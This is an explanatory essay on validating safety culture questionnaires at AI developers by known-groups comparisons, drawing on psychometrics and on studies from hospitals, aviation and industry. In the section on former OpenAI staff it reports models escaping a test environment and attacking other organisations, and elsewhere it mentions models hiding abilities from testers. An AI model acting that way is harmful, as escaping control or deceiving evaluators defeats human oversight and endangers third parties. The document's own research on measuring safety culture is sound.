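# Known-groups validation of safety culture measures across AI teams and developers

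## What a known-groups test is and what it needs

A known-groups test checks a measure by comparing groups of people who, according to a theory stated beforehand, should differ on some attribute. A researcher gives every group the same questionnaire or other procedure and sees whether the scores differ as predicted. Psychologists have long used such tests on measures of attitude and personality. Researchers could also test measures of safety culture this way at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, by comparing teams within one company or comparing different companies.

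Suppose an AI company gives its staff a safety culture questionnaire. The alignment team, which works on making models behave as people intend, averages 4.2 out of 5. The product team, which turns models into things customers can use, averages 3.6. (Both figures are invented.) This gap doesn't show that the questionnaire measures safety culture. Alignment researchers care about safety, which could explain their higher score, but the same gap would appear if the questionnaire measured familiarity with safety vocabulary, contentment at work, or a sense of which answers management hopes to see. If the product team had scored higher, a defender of the questionnaire could have explained that too, by saying that alignment researchers see more of what goes wrong and so judge their employer more harshly. If either result would have counted as a success, the actual result is not evidence that the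 questionnaire works.

### Culture, climate and instruments

Safety culture is the set of shared values, norms and practices that shape how an organisation treats risk. The term is best established in the nuclear industry. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024), a paper on what AI developers should have to prove about their systems, uses the International Atomic Energy Agency's definition. The agency describes a strong safety culture as one in which safety issues get, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance".

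Safety climate, a narrower concept than safety culture, is the staff's shared perceptions of how much safety counts at work. It is the part of culture that surveys measure best. The 4.2 in the example is an average of those perceptions on the day people filled in the form. Culture also includes what people do when a worrying test result conflicts with a launch date, but a questionnaire can capture that only through what they say about it.

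An instrument here is any standard procedure that yields a culture score, such as a questionnaire, an interview that researchers code by fixed rules, or a set of behavioural indicators. According to Wasil and colleagues, the nuclear agency's review teams combine methods: they watch operations, read documents, interview and survey staff, and look at the organisation's record of decisions. A known-groups test applies to any of these, provided the procedure and the scoring stay the same from group to group.

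Some scholars distrust attempts to measure safety culture. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI can learn from disasters in other technologies, draws on the sociologist Susan Silbey's warning against engineers who treat culture as something to install, like an operating system. On this view, culture determines which actions people consider open to them and legitimate, such as whether a junior pilot may override a senior one, but it does not carry out safety actions. Culture can still be measured, for instance by asking junior staff whether they could stop a launch or by counting how often they have tried. But a company with a high score has, at best, a culture that makes safeguards more likely to work, and it still needs the safeguards.

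### Why accident records are not enough

The most direct way to validate a safety culture score would be to give the questionnaire to many companies, wait, and see whether the low scorers have more catastrophes. Psychologists call this a test of predictive validity. It works when the outcome is common and everyone agrees it is the right one to measure.

Catastrophes at AI developers are too rare to show reliably which group of companies is safer. In an invented example, three companies founded around safety each have a 1% chance of a catastrophe per year, and three founded around speed each have a 2% chance. After ten years, there is still about a 40% chance that none of the six has had a catastrophe, and only a little over a one-third chance that the speed-founded companies have had more than the safety-founded ones. These rates are also far higher than anyone would accept. The illustrative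 risk thresholds in Wasil and colleagues go down to 1 in 100,000 for a widespread loss of control. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who wrote after the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* that a danger which has not yet led to catastrophe may still do so next time, unless engineers understand it completely.

Lesser incidents happen often enough to count, but many come to light only because an employee reports them, and employees report more where the culture is good. A long list of incidents may therefore mean that a company is careless or that its employees report problems honestly. Known-groups evidence is attractive because it doesn't require accidents, only groups expected, on theoretical grounds, to differ in safety culture.

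### Cronbach and Meehl on group differences

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the classic account of this kind of evidence. It defines a construct as an attribute that a theory postulates and that test performance is supposed to reflect. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of that unobserved attribute. The question arises whenever no available criterion or complete list of relevant behaviours fully defines the attribute. This is true of anxiety and rigidity, which the paper's intended readers wanted to measure, and also of safety culture.

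Cronbach and Meehl discuss group differences as one of several kinds of evidence. In their example, Thurstone and Chave supported a scale of attitudes toward the church by showing that church members and people who did not go to church scored differently. Cronbach and Meehl insist that the attitude is not the same as "the crude sociological fact of church attendance". Some people attend for the music or for their parents, and some believers stay at home. Still, if the two groups had scored the same, the result would have "seriously challenged the test". Almost any sensible theory of the attitude implies that it is related to attendance, so a scale that shows no such relation is probably measuring something else.

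They also make a less familiar argument, that a test can match the groups too well. They expect "only coarse correspondence" between score and group, because the groups' scores ought to overlap. For example, makers of intelligence tests choose items partly because older children do better on them, but an item that correlated .95 with age among elementary school pupils would be suspect, because it would measure little more than the child's age.

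Suppose individual scores on the two teams have a standard deviation of 0.8 around each team's average, and a randomly chosen alignment researcher outscores a randomly chosen product engineer about 70% of the time. One would expect that sort of overlap from a real attitude. If the standard deviation were 0.1 and the averages stayed the same, virtually every alignment researcher would outscore every engineer, and whoever runs the test should then read the items. They would probably include statements such as "I spend most of my week on making models safer", which sort people perfectly by job description but carry no information about culture.

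Cronbach and Meehl also use more than one comparison to support a measure. They imagine a test, X, proposed as a measure of proneness to anxiety. Average scores are highest for patients with an anxiety state, followed by patients with reactive depression, people classed as normal, and psychopathic personalities, as the theory implies. Four groups would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in 24, compared with one time in two for a pair. X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the person is, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aim, which makes it fairly safe to reject the idea that X measures academic ambition. A safety culture questionnaire needs the same checks. If its scores follow job satisfaction as closely as they follow team, the gap between 4.2 and 3.6 could reflect job satisfaction instead of safety culture.

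A failed prediction is harder to interpret than a successful one. Cronbach and Meehl observe that when two tests that ought to correlate do not, nobody can tell whether the fault lies in one test, the other, or the idea of the construct. Likewise, if alignment and product staff score alike on a safety culture questionnaire, the questionnaire may be poor, or the theory that these teams differ may be wrong.

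In 1984 John Hattie and Ray Cooksey published a worked procedure for known-groups testing, *Procedures for Assessing the Validities of Tests Using the "Known-Groups" Method*. Its principle is that scores on a valid test should discriminate between groups that theory says are different. The procedure uses only group means, so a researcher can apply it to published averages without seeing individual answers. This is useful because AI developers might release a team average but refuse anything finer. However, means don't show how much the teams' scores overlap. Averages of 4.2 and 3.6 are equally compatible with a standard deviation of 0.8, where the scores overlap plausibly, and one of 0.1, where they barely overlap, which is implausible. Means alone can therefore reveal that a questionnaire fails to separate the teams, but not that it separates them suspiciously well.

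### Four requirements

A known-groups test of safety culture needs a theory that predicts which team will score higher, on which questions, and why. The researcher has to write the prediction down before seeing any scores. Predicting only that alignment and product teams will differ is too weak, because any gap would satisfy it. The predicted direction may well vary by question. For example, alignment staff could plausibly report more personal concern about risk than product staff do, but less confidence that management listens.

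A known-groups test also needs group labels that are assigned independently of the scores. A group label is the category to which the researcher assigns a team or company, such as "alignment" or "speed-founded". Cronbach and Meehl show how unreliable such an assignment can be with the example of a psychiatrist whose ratings of "compulsive rigidity" are the standard for judging a test that counts dots in a patient's drawing. When asked about one patient, the psychiatrist explains that the man seemed easygoing but had leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, and that this tipped the rating toward "rigid". Straightening blotters is no better a sample of rigidity than counting dots. An outsider who labels a company safety-minded from a few interviews and a mission statement is relying on similarly weak evidence. The problem is worse if the company's reputation influences both its label and its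 employees' answers, which is known as contamination.

Rough labels need not always remain the standard for judging a measure, though. Teachers' opinions of their pupils were once the standard for judging intelligence tests, but Cronbach and Meehl point out that psychologists later came to trust a good test over a teacher who disagreed with it. That trust required a lot of other evidence, and no such evidence yet exists for safety culture at AI companies.

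The answers must also be comparable across groups. Two people who hold the same view of their employer should answer the items alike whichever group they belong to, a condition statisticians call measurement invariance. This condition fails easily when groups interpret an item differently. Asked whether colleagues "raise serious safety concerns", an alignment researcher may think of a model that deceives its overseers, while a product engineer thinks of leaked customer data. Their scores may then not show whether they hold the same view.

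Finally, the test needs enough groups, and a survey of many people can still include too few companies. If each of the six invented companies supplies 200 respondents, the survey covers 1,200 people, but the claim that safety-founded companies have stronger cultures is about companies, so the relevant sample size is six. With one company of each kind, the safety-founded one would score higher half the time by chance alone. With three of each, there are 20 ways to pick which three companies take the top places, so even a perfect separation of the two kinds would occur by chance one time in 20.

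Teams are easier to find in large numbers than developers. *Empirical Analysis of Risk Culture in Financial Institutions* describes a survey of 113 business units in three large banks. In 95% of the units, staff shared a perception of the risk culture, whether good or bad, and scores varied between units within each bank. If AI companies are at all similar, a single developer could supply many usable groups. However, such a study would validate only comparisons between teams. Evidence of validity supports one interpretation of a score for one purpose, so a questionnaire that correctly ranks teams within a company may still rank companies wrongly.

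### Who would use a validated measure

Wasil and colleagues suggest that regulators could require a developer to score high enough on an independent safety culture assessment as part of its case that its systems are safe. A company's board could use the same score to find out which teams hesitate to bring it bad news.

European rules currently come closest to requiring such a measure. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, among others. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories. Measure 8.3 in that chapter (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*) commits signatories to promoting "a healthy risk culture". It gives seven examples of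 indicators, such as active use of internal reporting channels and the absence of retaliation against whistleblowers. Another is that anonymous surveys find staff comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, aware of the channels for doing so, and familiar with the company's safety framework.

Measure 8.3 does not specify a questionnaire or a passing score, and it does not require evidence that the answers mean what they seem to mean. Only the part about comfort concerns climate in the usual sense. The other two parts test knowledge, which a company can raise with posters and training videos. The Code requires model evaluations to meet a defined standard of rigour that includes internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, but Measure 8.3 sets no such standard for staff surveys.

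Auditors would be the other main users. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts with access to confidential information check developers of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its safety culture, and report that assessment of culture is "comparatively rare". Because culture changes slowly, they propose that auditors review it in depth once or twice a year.

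Brundage and colleagues' scheme has four levels of assurance. The second level includes interviews across several functions to learn how decisions get made in practice. A "cross-functional safety culture assessment" appears only at the third, an engagement lasting several years that they consider possible by early 2027 if heavy investment starts soon. The entry for that level doesn't specify what the assessment would consist of. Yet they also want auditors to protect the construct validity of their evaluations and to guard their criteria against gaming. A culture assessment that had passed a known-groups test would partly meet the first of these aims.

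Without a known-groups test, a rating can give credit for evidence that has little to do with safety culture. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' published safety policies and gives xAI's policy 50% for strong risk culture. It credits the policy as the only one to mention employee surveys. But the passage it quotes is about asking staff to predict AI progress, such as capability gains and benchmark results, and their answers would reveal almost nothing about how xAI treats risk.

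No published known-groups validation of a safety culture instrument at frontier AI developers had turned up by October 2026, though a company may have run one privately. The closest published work is *Measuring AI Leadership* (2026), which develops a questionnaire for organisations built around AI. It starts with 180 candidate items and keeps 108, on subjects that include a psychologically safe climate and accountability for what AI systems do. The paper applies exploratory factor analysis, which finds answers that rise and fall together, to all 180 items. This is useful groundwork, but the questionnaire is meant to measure leadership, and items can correlate without distinguishing an organisation that takes safety seriously from one that does not.

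## What known-groups tests of safety culture found in other industries

Researchers in factories, hospitals and transport have compared groups on safety questionnaires since 1980, but few of these comparisons meet all the requirements of a known-groups test. *Measuring Safety Climate in Aviation*, a review of 23 studies of commercial and military flying, concludes that most of the studies did not test whether their questionnaire could distinguish between organisations or staff with different safety performance. The reviewers found little wrong with the content of the questionnaires, which covered much the same topics as those in other dangerous industries, but covering the right topics does not ensure that careful and careless airlines will get different scores.

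### Labels from inspectors and supervisors

One of the best designs, and the oldest, is Dov Zohar's 1980 study of 20 industrial companies in Israel, for which he devised what later researchers call the first safety climate scale. Workers answered 40 items about how much safe conduct mattered in their company, on subjects such as managers' attitudes to safety and the status of safety staff. Zohar compared the companies' scores with safety inspectors' judgments of how effective each company's safety programme was. Employees of the same company tended to give similar answers, and inspectors tended to judge the programmes of higher-scoring companies more effective.

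The strength of this design is that the inspectors took no part in the survey. If workers at a factory gave favourable answers just because they were happy with their pay, an inspector would have no particular reason to rate its safety programme highly. Inspectors' judgments are still opinions, though, and can rest on a factory's reputation. The inspectors were also judging safety programmes, so a factory with good machine guards and complete training records might be rated highly even if nobody there dared to stop the production line.

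Twenty companies is also a small sample, so a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With six AI companies, it would have to reach about 0.81, which is higher than one could reasonably expect when the questionnaire and the inspectors are both somewhat unreliable.

Sherry (2018), in *Further Validation of Safety Culture Measurement Tool*, grouped individual employees rather than companies. He invited all 1,800 employees of a large commuter railway to take a safety culture survey, which he ran twice. He then compared employees whom supervisors had noted for safe working practices with those noted for unsafe ones. Both groups had received spoken or written feedback from a supervisor. The safe group scored higher on the survey's subscales, by margins that chance alone would rarely produce.

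This was a real test with a clear direction, and Sherry counts it as a success. However, the feedback itself could have caused the gap. An employee whose supervisor has just reprimanded them for an unsafe practice may think less of management's commitment to safety, and praise may have the opposite effect. Ruling this out would require scores from before the feedback. The comparison also covered only one railway, so it can't show whether the survey would distinguish a safe railway from a dangerous one.

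### Scores before and after accidents

The same timing problem arises when researchers use accidents to define the groups. *Leading and lagging* (Payne, 2010) examines process safety in the chemical industry, meaning the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions rather than slips and falls. Payne calls safety climate a leading indicator when researchers link current scores to later incidents, and a lagging indicator when they link them to earlier ones. Payne thinks a climate measure should be both. For validation, though, the leading relationship is much more informative, because an accident can change the opinions of everyone who lived through it.

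The Baker Panel's survey of BP's US refineries cannot separate the culture that preceded an accident from the reaction to it. The panel, which reported in 2007, surveyed staff only after the explosion that killed 15 people at the Texas City refinery in March 2005. A low score at Texas City could therefore have reflected either a bad culture that contributed to the explosion or the anger and grief that followed it. The refineries otherwise look like ideal known groups, because they had the same owner and one had just had a catastrophe.

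Some evidence runs in the other direction, from scores to later outcomes. Sexton, Helmreich and colleagues (2006), in *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire*, mention that the Michigan intensive care units with the highest scores on their questionnaire later had the lowest rates of bloodstream infection. Infection is a good outcome to test against because a laboratory can confirm it regardless of what staff think of their hospital. However, the source is a personal communication from a colleague, without the figures needed to judge the result.

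In the Norwegian oil industry, by contrast, accounts of Stian Antonsen's 2009 study report that a safety culture survey of the Snorre Alpha platform gave no warning before its gas blowout in November 2004. One case can't show that such surveys are useless, since a good culture makes accidents less likely but not impossible. But it shows how a survey could measure safety climate correctly and still be poor at warning of accidents, because staff can sincerely agree that their platform is well run and be wrong.

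### Hospital staff and naval aviators

In 2003, David Gaba and colleagues put 23 similar questions to employees of 15 hospitals and to naval aviators from 226 squadrons. Before counting the answers, they defined which response to each question was "problematic", meaning that it suggested the absence of a safety climate. Naval aviation is a standard example of a high-reliability organisation, one that does dangerous work with few accidents, so the aviators would be expected to give fewer problematic responses. The aviators gave problematic responses 5.6% of the time, compared with 17.5% for hospital staff. On some questions the hospital rate was up to 12 times higher.

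A second comparison, using surveys from about 2007, included more hospital staff. It covered 67 US hospitals, 30 veterans' hospitals and 35 squadrons, and the aviators' safety climate was again about three times better on average. However, 41% of those invited in the 67 hospitals replied, compared with 82% of the aviators, so the hospital results depend more on who chose to answer.

These comparisons passed the researchers' test, and the gap is large. But they covered only two industries, despite including hundreds of squadrons and dozens of hospitals. Aviators and hospital workers differ in training, rank, selection and how freely they can criticise their superiors, and any of these could affect their answers. A questionnaire that measured military discipline would probably have separated the two groups too.

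In the hospital survey, 20.9% of responses from emergency departments, operating rooms and other high-hazard areas were problematic, which is worse than the hospital average. APSF (2003), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, describes these areas as the places "where safety culture should be strongest". If that is the prediction, the questionnaire results contradict it. Another possible explanation is that people who work close to danger judge safety more harshly, which could also be offered as an explanation if an AI developer's alignment team scored low.

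### Differences that nobody predicted

Many studies show only that different groups score differently on a questionnaire. In one of the more careful examples, *Nordic Safety Climate Questionnaire (NOSACQ-50)*, Kines, Lappalainen and colleagues (2011) surveyed construction workers in five Nordic countries with an early version of their questionnaire, which has seven scales on subjects such as management's priority for safety, fair treatment after accidents and workers' acceptance of risk. They excluded 93 people who appeared not to have noticed that some items were worded in reverse, which left 660. They then compared the 34 building sites that had at least eight respondents and found significant differences on all seven scales.

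The intraclass correlation, the share of variance in scores that lies between groups, ranged from 0.08 to 0.19, so at least 81% of the variation was among people on the same site. Cronbach and Meehl would have expected this much overlap between groups for a real attitude. The figure for safety motivation, a personal attitude, was only 0.04. This is reassuring because climate scores should depend more on where people work than motivation scores do. Sites with higher climate scores also tended to report fewer safety violations, a relationship that was significant for six of the seven scales.

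Kines and colleagues are too generous in taking the differences between sites as further confirmation that the questionnaire is valid. They did not predict which sites would score higher, and sites would probably also have differed on a questionnaire about how well workers got on with their foreman. The violations do not provide an outside label either, because they came from the same workers who rated the climate.

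The sites were also in different countries. Kines and colleagues found that some items worked differently from country to country, but kept several of them to keep the scales from becoming too short. Some of the variation between sites could therefore come from differences between countries or translations. Asking labour inspectors in each country to rank the sites before the survey would have made the test much stronger.

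*Work safety climate. Comparison of selected occupational groups* (Stasiła-Sieradzka, Chudzicka-Czupała and Znajmiecka-Sikora, 2020) compared 2,995 Polish workers: 1,331 on production lines, 1,431 in shops and 233 mine rescuers. The researchers chose not to predict how the groups would differ because they had found no earlier comparisons of these occupations. The groups' scores differed significantly on eight of ten dimensions of safety climate.

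That was honest, and the results may help employers design training, but they do little to validate the questionnaire. The shop workers were 84% women with an average age of 29, while the mine rescuers were all men with an average age of 40. With almost 3,000 respondents, even small effects of age or sex would be statistically significant. A proper prediction was possible, because mine rescuers go into fires and collapses in fixed teams whose members have to watch one another constantly, so one might expect them to score highest on safe behaviour. If they hadn't, that result would have needed explaining.

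Sexton and colleagues also found large differences within organisations. They surveyed health workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and New Zealand, and received replies from 10,843 people in 203 clinical areas, such as intensive care units and operating rooms. About one in five respondents said it was difficult to speak up about a problem with patient care, but the share ranged from 0% to 50% across clinical areas. Some of this range is due to chance, because the average area had only about 53 respondents. If the true rate were 20% everywhere, the share in an area of that size would usually fall between 9% and 31%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole range.

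Sexton and colleagues add that safety climate generally varies more between fleets and departments within an airline than between airlines. If the same is true of AI developers, comparing company averages will miss most of the variation in safety climate, and a few unusual teams could determine which company scores higher.

### A failed prediction in home care

In a recent Swiss study, a known-groups test failed without much effect on the study's conclusion. Martins, Bucher Andary and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation and Psychometric Evaluation of a Patient Safety Culture Instrument*, adapted a nursing-home questionnaire for people who care for clients at home. They invited 1,609 employees of two agencies and analysed 672 replies. Based on an earlier study, they expected staff who did not spend most of their time in direct care to rate safety culture higher.

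These 99 people averaged 3.98 out of 5, and the 564 who mainly did direct care averaged 3.92. The difference was in the predicted direction, but p = 0.257, so a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time if the two groups did not differ.

The small number of people outside direct care explains only part of the failure. Working back from the p-value gives a plausible range of about −0.04 to 0.16 for the true gap, so the survey was large enough to make a substantial difference between the groups unlikely. The cause is unclear. The questionnaire may be insensitive, or the expected difference may not exist in these two agencies, where office staff and carers might see safety in much the same way.

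Martins and colleagues also compared people by their response to the item "I would tell friends that this is a safe home care organisation ...". People who answered yes had significantly higher safety culture scores than people who answered maybe or no (p < 0.001). In the abstract, the researchers write that people outside direct care and people willing to recommend the organisation rated safety culture higher. They do not mention there that the difference for people outside direct care was not significant, and they conclude that the questionnaire is valid.

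The second comparison is much weaker evidence than the first would have been, because it relies on an opinion rather than a fact about somebody's job, such as whether they spend most of the day with clients. Whether they would recommend the agency to friends as safe is nearly the same opinion that the questionnaire measures. Another item, for example, is that the organisation "provides safe care/services to clients". Somebody who agrees with that will naturally say yes to the question about friends, so the comparison shows that people answer similar questions fairly consistently.

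The comparison also can't rule out the most obvious rival explanation, that the questionnaire measured only how much people liked their employer. People who liked their employer would give it high marks throughout and recommend it to their friends, which would produce the same result. Other results in the study fit this explanation well. The total score correlated 0.72 with respondents' overall rating of client safety, but also 0.68 with a separate questionnaire on psychosocial safety climate, which concerns how well an organisation protects its staff's psychological health. Martins and colleagues expected both correlations, since management's commitment to safety could drive both climates, but a generally good opinion of the agency would produce them too.

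Agreement between two opinions, which psychologists call convergent evidence, is useful, and a questionnaire without it would be suspect. But such agreement should not replace a known-groups test. Records of falls or medication errors in each team could have supplied labels independent of staff opinion. Researchers would make the same mistake at an AI developer if they grouped employees by whether they think their company is responsible, then reported that those who think so rate its safety culture higher.

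### The gap between managers and front-line staff

Managers usually describe their organisation's safety more favourably than the people who do the hands-on work. Sara Singer and colleagues have documented this in US hospitals, using surveys large enough to compare many kinds of staff. Singer, Meterko and colleagues (2007), for instance, developed a 38-item questionnaire and received 21,496 replies from 105 hospitals. The earlier survey of 15 hospitals had found a related divide. APSF reported that clinicians were more pessimistic than non-clinicians, and that nurses were the most pessimistic.

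Healthcare studies found similar gaps between managers and other staff. *Patient safety climate in general public hospitals in China* reports that 10.19% of physicians' responses and 7.45% of managers' were problematic, meaning they suggested a poor safety climate, after adjustment for other staff and hospital characteristics. In *Differences between professionals' views on patient safety culture*, a comparison of long-term and acute care, managers averaged 3.91 on whether hospital management provides a climate that promotes patient safety, while practical nurses averaged 3.21. Only 23 managers took part, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In *Safety climate in hospitals*, a study of 713 Austrian nurses and midwives, Glarcher, Kaiser and colleagues (2022) found that managers differed significantly from other staff, but the effect was small.

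Managers do not always rate safety climate highest. *In Search of Differences in the Perception of Safety Climate by Employees* (Znajmiecka, Roszko-Wójtowicz and Stasiła-Sieradzka, 2022) reports a survey of 203 people at the Polish branch of a manufacturer, using a scale from 50 to 250. Specialists, a category that included engineers and the health and safety staff, averaged 189.55, slightly above managers at 187.72. Those in "executive" positions, apparently the workers who carry out production, averaged 182.12. The hypothesis was only that position would make some difference, so any order of the groups would have confirmed it.

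Which group gives more problematic responses can also depend on the topic, and an overall average would hide this. In *Survey on patient safety climate in public hospitals in China*, under 1% of managers' responses about resources for safety were problematic, compared with about 9% of physicians'. But on psychological safety, which concerns whether people feel able to speak up, 11.4% of managers' responses were problematic, compared with 7.0% of physicians' and 6.5% of nurses'.

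Two specialists in the same hospital can rate the same managers differently. Nelson, Stone and colleagues (2011), in *Patient Safety Climate*, compared infection preventionists with quality directors at 149 Californian hospitals where both had replied. The infection preventionists scored senior management's engagement with safety at 21.4, and the quality directors scored it at 20.4. Because each pair worked at the same hospital, the gap must come from the two jobs or the people who hold them, not from differences between hospitals.

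In any comparison between companies, the mix of respondents can create a difference where none exists. Suppose two organisations both have the averages of 3.91 for managers and 3.21 for practical nurses. If managers make up 30% of respondents in the first and 10% in the second, and the rest are practical nurses, the first will average 3.42 and the second 3.28. That gap of 0.14 is more than twice the one in the home-care study, and it comes entirely from the mix of respondents.

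The gap between managers' and front-line staff's scores makes a weak known-groups test, even though researchers can predict it with some confidence. Both groups work in the same organisation, so they differ mostly in how they see one safety culture. A questionnaire that failed to reproduce the gap might deserve suspicion, but reproducing it would show only that the questionnaire responds to people's position, and a questionnaire about pay or job satisfaction might well do the same. The gap also doesn't show which group is right, since managers may be out of touch or may know about safety work that nurses never see.

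### Inspection and visible hazards at AI developers

The AI industry has no established equivalent of Zohar's inspectors, who visited many companies and judged them all by the same standard. The auditors whom Brundage and colleagues propose could eventually fill that role. Until such judgments exist, researchers will have much less evidence than Zohar had for sorting AI companies into safer and less safe groups before a survey. Sorting teams within a single developer should be easier, because the company can check its own records of whether teams completed required safety tests before a release, much as the railway could use its supervisors' observations.

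Staff in the older industries could also see many of the hazards they were judging. A construction worker can see that a guardrail is missing, and a nurse may notice a wrong dose. Visibility still varied by job, and in the home-care survey, people outside direct care chose "does not apply or don't know" more often than carers did. Most employees of an AI developer are in a similar position to those non-care staff when they judge the gravest risks from AI. Even specialists find it difficult to establish whether a model is hiding abilities from its testers, and a salesperson or payroll manager can do little more than repeat what colleagues say. Chemical plants and refineries are a closer precedent than building sites because their worst accidents are also rare and can develop out of sight.

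Questions about how people behave should transfer to AI developers more easily than questions about how safe the technology is. The hospital surveys include items on whether a manager takes suggestions seriously and whether the manager wants staff to take shortcuts under pressure. An engineer at an AI company could answer both from experience. But wording that works in a hospital would still need a new known-groups test at an AI developer. Kines and colleagues gave their construction questionnaire to 288 Swedish food workers and found that the items grouped together in much the same way, but they did not report whether it still distinguished one workplace from another.

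## Predicting how teams inside one developer should differ

Whether an alignment team should score higher than a product team depends on what the questions measure. Alignment researchers are probably more committed to safety themselves, but they may rate management's commitment lower than product teams do, because they see more of what goes wrong with the company's models.

These two differences can cancel out. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the alignment team averages 4.5 out of 5 on personal commitment and 3.1 on management's priorities, while the product team averages 3.8 on both. Both teams then average 3.8 overall, so a researcher who looks only at the total will conclude that the questionnaire can't distinguish them, even though their scores differ clearly on both subjects.

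The researcher therefore needs a separate prediction for each kind of item. At least four kinds are worth separating:

- Own commitment: "I would delay my own project to follow up a safety problem."
- Own team's practice: "My team finishes its safety checks before it hands work over."
- Management's priorities: "Senior managers would postpone a launch to finish safety work."
- Ease of raising concerns: "I could tell a senior manager about a safety problem without harming my career."

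The first kind measures a personal attitude and not safety climate, but it is useful as a comparison for the other three.

### Hypotheses from people who left OpenAI

Former employees' accounts of OpenAI are a good source of hypotheses, because they describe what particular staff saw. The most detailed recent account is "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay in *The Atlantic* by David Robinson, who resigned in autumn 2026. He spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its preparedness framework (its rules for models that could cause severe harm) and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express article *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

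Robinson mainly criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. According to CursDeGuvernare's *Un angajat OpenAI responsabil de siguranța chatboților demisionează*, he argues that this approach guarantees periodic failures, and that these failures get bigger as the systems become more capable. He wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, but says he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

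In a passage that appears in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, he calls his colleagues smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but says the company still falls short of the care he thinks it needs. If he is right, the same person could sincerely score their own commitment high and management's priorities low.

OpenAI disputes the criticism. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. He added that OpenAI was tightening security where it does research and testing, training models to carry out tasks responsibly, working more with outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring.

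Both accounts could be true, since a company might pause often but only after something has gone wrong. Answers to an item on whether managers ever postpone a launch would probably fit OpenAI's account. An item on whether teams usually find serious problems before release would better test Robinson's.

Another hypothesis is that employees who can report security problems but meet resistance from executives might score high on ease of raising concerns and low on management's priorities. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes two employees who emailed security warnings to top executives months before OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked other organisations. Executives told them that testing had to move as fast as possible for the models to come out on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety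 and acts promptly on problems that people report. If the report is accurate, these employees were able to raise their concern, and the difficulty was in how executives responded.

Speaking up can also become harder suddenly. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* is an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies from Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before. They recall that staff used to raise concerns and disagree openly, and fear that the handling of their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to do so. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* reports that they were dismissed for policy violations involving sensitive information, while the three maintain that they followed the working norms of the time. They have an obvious stake in the dispute, but their account implies that scores for ease of raising concerns should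 fall after the dismissals, and fall most among safety staff.

An item on raising concerns also has to specify who hears them, because staff who tell each other everything may tell executives much less and outsiders nothing. The Irish Times reported that when the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly quit Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, a colleague wrote in a group chat that he had only said in public what they had all been saying.

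None of this shows that an alignment team and a product team would answer differently. Nearly all the critics worked on safety, all of them left, and contented employees have little reason to write essays about their employer. The closest contrast is an account by Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, relayed in The Vanguard's *Balancing Act*. He wrote that a significant number of staff did work on safety, and complained mainly that the company published too little of that work. But he was referring to work on hate speech, bioweapons and self-harm, so he and Robinson may have been judging different things.

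The hospital surveys also leave it unclear whether specialists judge safety culture more harshly. Staff in high-hazard areas appeared to, but infection preventionists did not. The idea is worth testing, though the result is uncertain.

### Expected signs for four teams

The table below applies these hypotheses to an imaginary developer. The pre-training team builds the base model, whose behavior is shaped by later training, and the security team protects models and systems from theft and intrusion. A plus sign means a team should score above the four-team average, a minus sign means below it, and a zero means close to it. A question mark means there are arguments for both a higher and a lower score, so no result should count for or against the questionnaire.

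| Kind of item | Alignment | Pre-training | Product | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own commitment | **+** Many took the job because they worry about risk | **−** Success means a more capable model | **−** Success means launches and customers | **+** Preventing harm is the purpose of the job |
| Own team's practice | **?** Cares more, but holds itself to stricter standards | **−** Experiments change too quickly for fixed checks | **?** Launch checklists raise the score and deadlines lower it | **+** Works through routine checks and access rules |
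| Management's priorities | **−** Sees failures, and sees launches go ahead anyway | **0** Sees the faults of raw models but few launch decisions | **+** Sees mostly the safeguards that reach customers | **−** Sees warnings give way to release dates |
| Ease of raising concerns | **+** Raising them is normal work; **−** if the company has recently dismissed safety staff | **0** Rarely has occasion to try | **−** A concern may hold up a colleague's launch | **+** Has set channels for reporting faults |

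These predicted signs are reasoned guesses, and someone who knows a particular company may have good grounds to change them. For example, product staff might find it easier than anyone else to raise concerns at a developer where product managers can veto a launch.

The most useful prediction in the table is that the alignment team will score above the product team on the first row and below it on the third. A questionnaire that measured only contentment at work would rank the two teams in the same order on both rows. The reversal could still occur because alignment researchers think well of themselves and badly of managers in general. To check for this, the survey can include an item on something else managers do, such as how fairly they handle promotions. If alignment staff rate managers just as low on promotions, their low score on safety priorities is weak evidence about safety.

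The third row also predicts that product will rank first and pre-training second, with the other two teams below them in either order. A random ranking of the four teams would match this prediction one time in 12.

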